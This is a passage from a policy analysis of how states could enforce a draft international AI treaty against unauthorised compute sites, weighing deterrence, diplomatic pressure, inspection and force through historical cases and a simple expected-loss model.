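- They should build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences.
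- They should allow inspections, which would help others to tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service.

Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a voluntary halt, because they expect states to break any treaty without verification or a threat of force. MIRI's draft treaty has both, so objections to MAIM also apply to the treaty's protective actions.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that states could misjudge a rival's AI progress because some of it is hard to observe. Chips and buildings are fairly easy to count, but a better training method can matter as much, and satellites can't photograph it. American officials said DeepSeek-R1 had surprised them in January 2025. In Arnold's hypothetical example, the United States sees China stockpiling chips, mistakes a national cloud service for an attempt to build superintelligence,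 and sabotages it. The United States could also miss a real breakthrough. Closer spying would make both errors less likely, but the same spies could steal the technology, so each side would try harder to keep them out.

Arnold adds that a sudden breakthrough might leave too little time to react, and that fear of one could make each side want to strike first. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that gradual progress would make sabotage hard to justify. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but a rival that improves its AI a little every month never takes an equally obvious step.

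Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that governments would carry out a threat of sabotage. American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, especially if they weren't sure that superintelligence was close or that sabotage would work.

Even a believable threat may not deter a state. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, writing for RAND, point out that a state which stops its project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. The threatened state may as well go ahead. If rivals had an 80% chance of destroying the example site's chips before training finished, the host would still gain on average from continuing if it valued the finished model at more than $3.1 billion, five times the price of the chips. That risk might stop a company, but it is unlikely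 to stop a government that thinks its survival depends on the model.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that many of these dangers come from the race itself. Governments would spy, misjudge and consider sabotage whether or not anyone had a theory about it, and agreed steps and inspections would make this less dangerous. They draw a clear line at AI systems doing AI research without people. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft, objects that such a process might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that governments could agree on an earlier line if necessary.

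They add that a vague red line can work too. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid, though other countries may not have wanted to. The threat can also work when the saboteur can't be identified, because a government that expects somebody to wreck its project has less reason to begin. A state that goes ahead anyway must spend money on protection, and others will be able to tell what it intends from its refusal of inspections.

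That last argument is limited, because a project that costs more and takes longer can still finish. Hendrycks and Khoja do say that in practice they don't expect any state to race on regardless of the consequences. Their point about identifying the saboteur holds only before an attack, because afterwards a government may blame the wrong country and retaliate against it. They also compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The threat of invasion did get inspectors into Iraq in 2002, but attacks on Iran ended most inspections there.

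A treaty like MIRI's would remove some of the vagueness, since it sets a limit of sixteen chips, which inspectors can count. But the limit is so low that breaking it might endanger nobody, and a nuclear-armed host would hardly believe that anyone would risk war over it. A threat to stop the last stage before superintelligence would be much more credible, but it would be much harder to know when to act on it.

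Other RAND researchers prefer to make attacks less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough to deter conflict. These approaches could calm relations between two powers that develop AI openly, but they do little about an unauthorised site, whose owner could use the same methods to protect it.

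### A worked comparison

A simple calculation helps to show which disagreements matter most when a government chooses between pressure and force. The expected loss from an option is

p(1 − q)H + eE.

Here p is the chance that the site is an unauthorised compute facility, and q is the chance that the option closes a real one in time. H is the harm if a real site stays open. e is the chance that the option leads to serious escalation, and E is the harm that escalation would cause. The first part of the formula measures the remaining danger from the site, and the second part measures the danger the acting state creates.

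These values are invented for illustration. Let H be 100. Pressure closes a real site 40% of the time and leads to escalation 2% of the time. Force succeeds 80% of the time and leads to escalation 20% of the time.

| Chance the site is real | Cost of escalation | Expected loss from pressure | Expected loss from force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 50 | 36 |
| 80% | 300 | 54 | 76 |
| 50% | 100 | 32 | 30 |

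In the top row, force leaves a loss of 16 from the site (0.8 × 0.2 × 100) and adds 20 from escalation (0.2 × 100). Pressure leaves a loss of 48 from the site and adds 2 from escalation. If the loss from escalation is three times as large, the acting state should prefer pressure. With these chances of success and escalation, pressure is better whenever the loss from escalation would be more than about 2.2 times the loss from leaving the site open, even if the acting state is certain that the site is real.

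When the evidence suggests that the suspicion is as likely to be wrong as right, force and pressure have almost the same expected loss, and inspection has a lower one. If inspectors can settle the matter without loss or delay, half the time they find nothing and the loss is zero. Otherwise the acting state uses force, with an expected loss of 40 (20 from the chance that force fails and 20 from escalation). The expected loss from inspecting first is therefore 20, compared with 30 for using force immediately.

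Real inspections take time and make mistakes, but inspecting first is still better than striking at once unless those flaws are large. The two options would become equally bad if the delay cut the chance that force would work from 80% to 60%. With no delay, inspectors could miss a real site one time in three before the advantage disappeared. If there is an 80% chance that the site is real, however, even a perfect inspection saves only 4, because the inspectors will usually confirm what the acting state already believes.

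The calculation treats pressure and force as alternatives, although a government can try one and then the other. In the top row, pressure followed by force against every host that hasn't closed its site gives an expected loss of about 25, lower than for either alone. This assumes that force works as well after the delay, and it includes strikes on hosts that have no forbidden site to close. The possibility of force may also make pressure more effective, or make the host hide its chips sooner. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses games in which each side chooses with the other's likely choice in mind. This is closer to the real problem but requires even more guesses.

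A single figure for escalation also leaves out how much the outcomes could vary. An average of 100 could mean a moderate cyberwar every time, or little harm in most cases and a catastrophe in a few. Many people would give the risk of catastrophe more weight than it gets in the average. The formula also treats a site as either closed in time or not, when a strike may only delay the work.

The harm H also depends on how likely the training run is to cause a catastrophe. Someone who shares MIRI's fears might set H at the loss of everything, and then no war could do much more harm, so force looks better whenever the evidence is reasonably good. But the site might finish its training run and produce an ordinary model. If only one such run in a hundred would lead to a catastrophe, H is a hundredth of the harm from that catastrophe, and a war just over 2% as harmful as the catastrophe would be enough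 to make pressure the better choice. Better satellites can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what the training would produce.

The formula leaves out the harm that sanctions or bombs would do to people even without wider escalation. It also omits damage to alliances and to the agreement the acting state is trying to enforce.

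## Effects on alliances and on treaty compliance

The damage a dispute does to alliances and treaties can last after the facility has closed. The state trying to close the facility needs its allies to withhold chips from the host state, share intelligence and provide bases. It also needs the other parties to the treaty to keep letting inspectors into their own data centres.

### Coercing an ally

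South Korea and Taiwan stayed under American protection after Washington made them give up nuclear projects in the 1970s. They had no other protector, and the harshest exchanges took place in private.

Public coercion of richer allies has gone less well. In June 1982 President Ronald Reagan extended American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to European companies that used American technology. The British government of Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally, told its companies to honour their contracts anyway, as did the French, Italian and West German governments. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. American controls on foreign-made chips rest on a similar claim to authority over products made with American technology, so allies could defy them in the same way.

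Threats can also achieve very little. Walsh (2026) reports in *Like it or not, the White House needs NATO to keep fighting* that an agreement with Denmark has cooled the quarrel over Greenland, which Trump had threatened to take by force. Bryan Clark, a former US Navy captain at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Walsh that the agreement put in writing the access that American forces already had.

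An ally that has felt this kind of pressure may try to depend less on the acting state. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners* reports that European and other governments fear Washington could use a "kill switch" on American AI systems to force them into diplomatic agreements, which is one reason they want computing of their own. The brief adds that in early 2026 their preference for domestic suppliers was still mostly a risk rather than established practice. If the fear grows, the acting state will have less leverage over its allies and more large data centres to worry about.

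### Suez, 1956

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, which belonged mainly to the British government and French shareholders. Britain, France and Israel secretly planned to attack Egypt, without telling the United States, whose support they would soon need. Israel invaded on 29 October, and Britain and France joined in, pretending that they only wanted to separate the two sides.

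After Britain and France vetoed an American ceasefire resolution in the Security Council, the General Assembly voted 64 to 5 for a ceasefire. Meanwhile, investors were selling sterling and the fighting had closed the Suez Canal to oil tankers. The United States refused to support a loan from the International Monetary Fund or send extra oil until Britain agreed to leave Egypt. Britain stopped fighting on 6 November and announced its withdrawal on 3 December, leaving Egypt in control of the canal. The Fund approved $1.3 billion in credit a week later.

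After the Suez crisis, Britain decided never to disagree so seriously with the United States again. In July 1958, less than two years later, the two governments signed an agreement to share information about nuclear weapons. France concluded that it could rely on neither Britain nor the United States. It sped up its own nuclear weapons programme, gave Israel more help with the Dimona reactor, and left NATO's integrated military command in 1966. Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in 1958, had other reasons for these policies, but Suez had strengthened the case for them.

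The same pressure therefore brought one ally closer and helped to drive another away. An acting state can't assume that relations with an ally will recover after a dispute just because they recovered after the last one.

### Iraq, 2003

Allies that opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq withheld less support than their public statements suggested. France threatened to veto a Security Council resolution authorising the invasion. France, Germany and Belgium also delayed NATO's plans to defend Turkey by about a month, because they thought the plans would treat war as inevitable. On 1 March, Turkey's parliament failed to approve the passage of some 62,000 American troops, so the United States could not launch its planned ground invasion from the north. But Germany let American forces use their bases there and had German soldiers guard them.

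The United States retaliated modestly against countries that had opposed the Iraq war. In December 2003 the Pentagon barred their companies from competing for $18.6 billion in reconstruction contracts. By June 2004 the Security Council had unanimously endorsed a new Iraqi government and NATO had agreed to train Iraqi troops, though France and Germany would not send trainers into Iraq.

Trust in American and British intelligence took much longer to recover. In August 2013 the British government asked parliament to support strikes on Syria after a chemical attack near Damascus. The House of Commons refused by 285 votes to 272, even though the evidence against Syria was much better than the evidence against Iraq had been. Many members mentioned Iraq. If a state attacked an ordinary data centre by mistake, its allies might still doubt its intelligence ten years later, when it had found an actual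 unauthorised AI facility.

### The strikes on Iran

The American strikes on Iran in June 2025 caused hardly any rift with allies. The bombers flew from Missouri, so the United States needed little from its allies, and the fighting ended within days. French President Emmanuel Macron said the strikes had no legal basis, while German Chancellor Friedrich Merz praised Israel for doing "dirty work" for everyone. That August, as the United States wanted, Britain, France and Germany started the process that restored UN sanctions on Iran a month later.

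The war that began in February 2026 has strained the alliance much more, because it is long and the United States needs European bases to fight it. Spain refused to let American forces use the bases at Rota and Morón for attacks on Iran, and on 30 March it closed its airspace to aircraft involved in them. Britain at first refused American requests, but on 1 March it allowed what it called defensive strikes from its bases. Allies that help also risk attack, as Britain found when a drone hit one of its bases in Cyprus.

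*美伊停火破裂，盟友在北约峰会纷纷后撤* (2026), a report by China's state broadcaster CCTV, describes the limits other allies had placed on their support by July. Italy allowed only logistical flights from its bases, France restricted attacks through its airspace, and Germany served as a supply hub without publicly endorsing the strikes. Many allies complained that Washington had not consulted them. Chinese state media have an interest in stressing Western divisions, but the American complaints about bases support the report's main point.

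The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said in April that the United States would have to re-examine whether NATO had become a "one-way street". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rebuked the allies over bases in June, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hegseth blasts Nato for not giving US access to European bases* (2026). In July Trump ordered his Treasury secretary to cut off all trade with Spain, for the second time. Spain's refusal to meet NATO's new target for military spending had also angered him. tv3.lt's *Iš Europos*, a Lithuanian report, notes that trade had continued normally after the first order in March. (The European Union negotiates trade as a bloc, so an embargo on one member would start a dispute with all of them.)

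By November relations seemed to be improving. Walsh reports that the United States had come to rely more on European bases because Iran was attacking American bases in the Middle East. American ships stopped in Europe for supplies and repairs, and wounded soldiers passed through Germany. A British general had taken over a NATO command in Norfolk, Virginia, whose staff had grown from 47 in 2024 to more than 500. But Washington was also replacing troops permanently based in Europe with shorter rotations. Clark thought countries might stop considering access to their bases a fair trade if American ground troops were no longer there to defend them.

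The allies had kept working together on inspection throughout. In November Britain, France and Germany joined the United States in accusing Iran of obstructing the IAEA.

| Dispute | What allies withheld | How long the rift lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Suez, 1956 | American credit, oil and votes | under two years with Britain, a decade or more with France |
| Iraq, 2003 | votes, troops, the route through Turkey | about a year for most practical cooperation, ten years or more for trust in intelligence |
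| Iran, June 2025 | almost nothing | weeks at most |
| Iran, 2026 | Spanish bases and airspace, and attacks from some other bases | at least eight months, easing by November |

A single raid on a data centre would probably resemble the June 2025 strikes more than the later war. The risk to the alliance grows if the host retaliates or rebuilds, because the acting state then has to ask its allies for more support.

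### When an ally wants action

Doing nothing can also damage an alliance. In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb the suspected reactor in Syria. Bush preferred diplomacy, and the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, told him he was disappointed. Israel bombed the building on its own that September. The alliance did not suffer, but the United States had lost control of the decision whether to strike.

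An ally that can't destroy the threat may try to match it, as South Korea did in the 1970s. In January 2023, with North Korea's arsenal growing, President Yoon Suk Yeol said South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the danger increased. In April, the United States promised to consult South Korea on nuclear planning and to send a submarine armed with nuclear missiles to visit, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state that decided against attacking a data centre could similarly offer its frightened allies intelligence and a say in what to do next.

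An AI treaty also limits the allies' own chips, which creates a further danger. In its post on countries outside its agreement, MIRI warns that members may abandon those limits and join a race if they doubt that anyone can stop a forbidden project. The acting state may therefore have to show that it is doing something, if only to keep the other members in the treaty.

### Why states break treaties

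The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states keep most of their treaty commitments most of the time. Governments join treaties that suit them, and following an agreed rule saves them from constantly recalculating their interests. In their view, most breaches happen because the wording is vague, because governments lack the money or skill to comply, or because large changes take time. They recommended managing the problem through reports, inspection, technical help and persistent questioning. They doubted that sanctions were worthwhile, because treaty members seldom agree to use them.

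The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), suggesting that compliance is high because most treaties require little of states. They call a treaty deep if it requires states to behave very differently from how they would have without it. States gain more by cheating on a deep treaty, so they must expect a greater loss to be deterred from cheating.

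Suppose that a state gains g by cheating, and that others detect and punish it with probability p, costing it L. Cheating doesn't pay if

pL > g.

The more a state could gain by breaking a treaty, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. As an illustration, if the chance of punishment is 50%, the penalty must exceed 4 for a shallow treaty that a state could gain 2 by breaking, and 100 for a deep treaty where the gain is 50. MIRI's draft is very deep, because it would stop the training that the leading AI companies most want to do.

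The most relevant test of the two theories is the dispute over a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was hundreds of kilometres inside the border. American satellites found it in 1983. Moscow claimed it was for tracking objects in space, and let members of the US Congress visit in 1987. The Reagan and Bush administrations refused to conclude a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons (START) until the radar was gone. In 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it and admitted that it had broken the treaty.

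Those who favour managing treaty violations can point out that nobody bombed the radar or left the treaty, and that questions and a visit made the Soviet excuse harder to maintain. Those who favour enforcement can reply that the Soviet Union gave way when it wanted something the United States was withholding. The new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, also wanted better relations anyway. The result took six years. There was time to wait because the radar was only half built, but there would not be if a data centre were already working.

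Ronald Mitchell's study of oil tankers, *Regime Design Matters* (1994), suggests a way to reduce the need for punishment. Captains widely ignored limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea because violations were hard to detect. Nearly all owners complied with a separate requirement to install expensive equipment that reduced discharges, because inspectors could see the equipment in port and a ship without it might not get the papers it needed to trade. A limit on AI training resembles the discharge limits, and a requirement to keep chips in declared buildings resembles the equipment requirement. The comparison does not hold for a government that never sends its chips through another state's port.

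### Ignorant hosts and guilty ones

Management suits a host that did not know about the site. The acting state can give the host the address, lend it technicians to disconnect the chips, and help it find out who bought them. If the acting state punishes the host, the next government that finds such a site will be tempted to keep quiet. Under Downs and colleagues' argument, a heavy penalty is also unnecessary, since this host gained nothing by cheating. But a government that faces no consequences for its ignorance has little reason to search its territory, so it would be fair to charge the host for the inspection.

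A government that accumulates 20,000 chips under a limit of sixteen has done so deliberately, and it has a much weaker claim to patience than one that misread the rule. Technical help would be useless, and the government could keep training AI models while it answered questions. The acting state has to threaten the host with losses greater than the gains it expects from the site, or offer it something better in exchange for closure. Management is still useful if the host wants to retreat, because talks can show it how to declare the chips and keep some benefit from them.

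At first the acting state may not know whether the host is complicit. It could tell the host about the site, demand that the chips be switched off within a day, and promise leniency if they are. If the host is complicit and the acting state waits a full week, the site could perform another 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is almost five times the draft's ceiling for new training, but only 5% of a run of 10^26 FLOP. The pipeline dispute suggests that threatening an innocent ally could do more harm than this delay.

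### Does force drive members out?

No country has yet left the Non-Proliferation Treaty because of an attack on its nuclear sites. North Korea, the only state to have left, had faced threats and sanctions, but nobody had bombed its nuclear sites. The attacked countries' record of cooperation with inspectors is less encouraging.

| Attack | Membership afterwards | Cooperation with inspectors |
|---|---|---|
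| Iraq, 1981 | stayed | routine visits continued while Iraq built a secret programme elsewhere |
| Iraq, 1991 | stayed | very wide access under the ceasefire, with obstruction |
| Iraq, 1998 | stayed | no disarmament inspections for almost four years |
| Syria, 2007 | stayed | one visit to the bombed site, then little until a new government promised access in 2025 |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | still a member in late November 2026 | no access to the bombed sites |

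Formal membership of a treaty is a poor measure of compliance. After 1981, Iraq ran a hidden nuclear weapons programme while in good standing under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran is still a member today but won't show inspectors its uranium.

These cases prove very little about the effect of force. They cover only three countries, and attacks on the same country are not independent of one another. If each attacked country had an even chance of leaving the treaty, all three would still stay one time in eight. Iraq had just lost a war in 1991 and had little choice but to stay. Syria was denying that it had ever had a reactor, and leaving would have undermined that denial. Nobody knows how much access any of the three would have allowed without an attack. Governments also tend to attack countries that are already cheating or suspected of it, so some of the later obstruction might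 have happened anyway.

The debate in Iran shows how an attack can weaken a state's case for staying in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty without making it leave. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) reports that support for leaving has spread beyond a few members of parliament. One former foreign minister claimed that all 290 members would sign if the supreme leader agreed. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, asked the authorities to consider leaving, according to Xinhua's *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (2026). Supporters of leaving argue that membership did not protect Iran from two rounds of bombing, and some say that only a nuclear weapon would protect it.

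The opponents' arguments are mostly practical. Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on parliament's national security committee, warned that leaving the treaty would look like a step towards a weapon and help other countries to unite against Iran. He also says, in the Egyptian outlet Veto's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), that senior officials have ruled out leaving and that Iran should leave only once it has a weapon. His position offers little reassurance, because Iran might then stay in the treaty only while it needed cover for building one.

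On 23 November Iran's foreign ministry said nobody had told it of a decision to leave the NPT (TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA*). The same day the head of the security committee said parliament could quickly pass a law on withdrawal if the leadership wanted one (TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). Iran has also told the IAEA of its "firm commitment" to resume inspections once conditions allow (The New Indian Express' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026).

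Using force can make inspectors look like part of the attack. An Iranian deputy foreign minister suggested in November that the IAEA probably wanted to visit the bombed sites to see how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). A report on the damage would help anyone planning another strike, though he also had an obvious reason to make the claim. A state hosting a bombed data centre could make the same objection.

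An attack can also disrupt cooperation among the other members. In September 1982, the IAEA's annual conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, partly because of Israel's raid on Iraq's reactor. The United States walked out and suspended its participation in the agency for several months.

### Selective enforcement

India is the usual example of a rule being relaxed for a useful partner. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After it conducted a nuclear test in 1974, the United States and other exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to a country like India unless it opened all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. When India tested weapons again in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions but lifted most of them within three years.

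In 2005 President Bush offered India civilian nuclear trade. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection, but left the other eight uninspected and kept its weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made an exception to its export rules for India in September 2008, and the agreement with the United States took effect that year.

Defenders of the US-India nuclear deal, including the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, argued that India was never going to disarm and that some inspection was better than none. Critics objected that India now had a benefit other countries had earned by giving up nuclear weapons. Pakistan asked for a similar deal, and Washington refused. China then sold Pakistan two more reactors, claiming an older agreement allowed the sale. Iran could also complain that Washington was rewarding a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty while punishing a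 member. No country left the treaty over the deal, so any harm it did to compliance is hard to measure.

An agreement on AI would face the same temptation. Suppose Washington bombs a data centre in an unfriendly country and then helps a friendly one register a similar site late. The Chayeses would worry that members would stop seeing the limit as a rule they ought to follow. Such favouritism would also weaken deterrence. Under the formula given earlier, if a powerful friend cuts the chance of punishment from 50% to 10%, the penalty needed to deter a state that could gain 50 by cheating rises from 100 to 500. Either member of the draft's Executive Council could offer a friend that kind of protection.

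A rule can allow exceptions without favouring allies if the parties write down the terms beforehand. For example, any host that declares its chips before an inspection, stops training and accepts monitoring could receive the same treatment, whoever its allies are.

### Leaving MIRI's agreement

Under Article XV of the draft treaty, a party may withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It must give twelve months' notice, compared with three months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and 90 days for the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year it must help the other parties ensure that it can't build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must move all its large groups of chips, and its equipment for making advanced chips, to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, it can still face protective actions,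 up to and including attack.

Scher and colleagues know of no earlier treaty with terms this strict. They fear that one country's withdrawal could start a race, and they acknowledge that penalties did not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A government that wants to leave in order to build superintelligence has no reason to hand over its chips first. If it announced its departure and kept 20,000 chips running for the whole notice period, it could do 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training. Somebody would have to take the chips away, as with any other unauthorised site. Under the clause, however, the government remains a member for a year after giving notice, so refusing to give up the chips during that time would be a breach, and the other parties could lawfully respond with countermeasures.

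It would bind the United States and China least, because a departing power could veto any destination for its own chips as long as it kept its seat on the council.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods that they left out. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's chips. New chips could be designed to stop working without regular approval from several countries, or the parties could put the most important data centres in third countries. These methods would work faster than a promise, but they would also let a rival shut down a country's AI during an unrelated crisis. In a milder precedent, the Security Council in 2009 encouraged nuclear exporters to demand the right to take back equipment if a buyer leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chip sellers could put the same condition in their contracts, though they would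 have trouble recovering the chips.

The strict terms might also deter countries from joining. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that easy exit encourages governments to join and accept more demanding rules, though it also makes the treaty less stable. A country with a million H100-equivalents would have to surrender hardware worth about $31 billion at 2025 prices if it left. It would also have to trust the council not to change the rules once leaving had become so expensive.

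Staying outside the treaty also carries risks, because outsiders can face the same protective actions and can't buy chips from members. A country with few chips therefore loses little by accepting the clause, but countries with many chips give up far more, and MIRI's post describes their membership as vital. Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route that might help, in which governments first share information about their data centres voluntarily and later accept binding limits. Governments would then have some experience of each other's behaviour before making it so hard to leave.

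### Diplomatic pressure and forced inspection

Diplomatic pressure usually harms alliances less than forced inspection does, because allies can join it without sending soldiers or becoming targets. It can still split an alliance if the allies bear most of the cost, as the pipeline dispute showed. It also gives allies time to examine the evidence, which matters after the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons.

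Forced inspection can keep allies together as long as the host admits the inspectors. All fifteen members of the Security Council voted for the resolution that returned inspectors to Iraq in 2002, and France's president, Jacques Chirac, accepted that the American military build-up had helped to get them in. The allies split over whether to invade while inspections were still under way. An acting state that wants its allies' support should therefore agree with them beforehand on what counts as a refusal by the host and what will follow it. If it sends troops in without the host's consent, it will need bases and permission to fly over other countries, and the 2026 war suggests that several allies would refuse.

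Diplomatic pressure also has a better record on compliance than forced inspection. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, partly because Canada and the United States insisted. But it signed the contract for a French plutonium plant that same month, so the acting state can't assume that a host will comply because it has signed an agreement. North Korea left the treaty under pressure, and it had less to lose by leaving than South Korea did.

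Threatening a forced inspection can improve compliance if the host admits monitors and agrees to let them stay. It can also show other treaty members that admitting inspectors is safer than refusing them, provided that the acting state does not attack a host that has complied. Armed entry lets the acting state collect evidence once, but the host will probably not readmit anyone voluntarily. Armed entry is still better than a strike for persuading other members, because neutral experts can show them what was in the building.

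A government that turns to force may later return to pressure. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* reports that on 13 November 2026, almost nine months into the war with Iran, Rubio said the economic pain was so great that military action was no longer needed.
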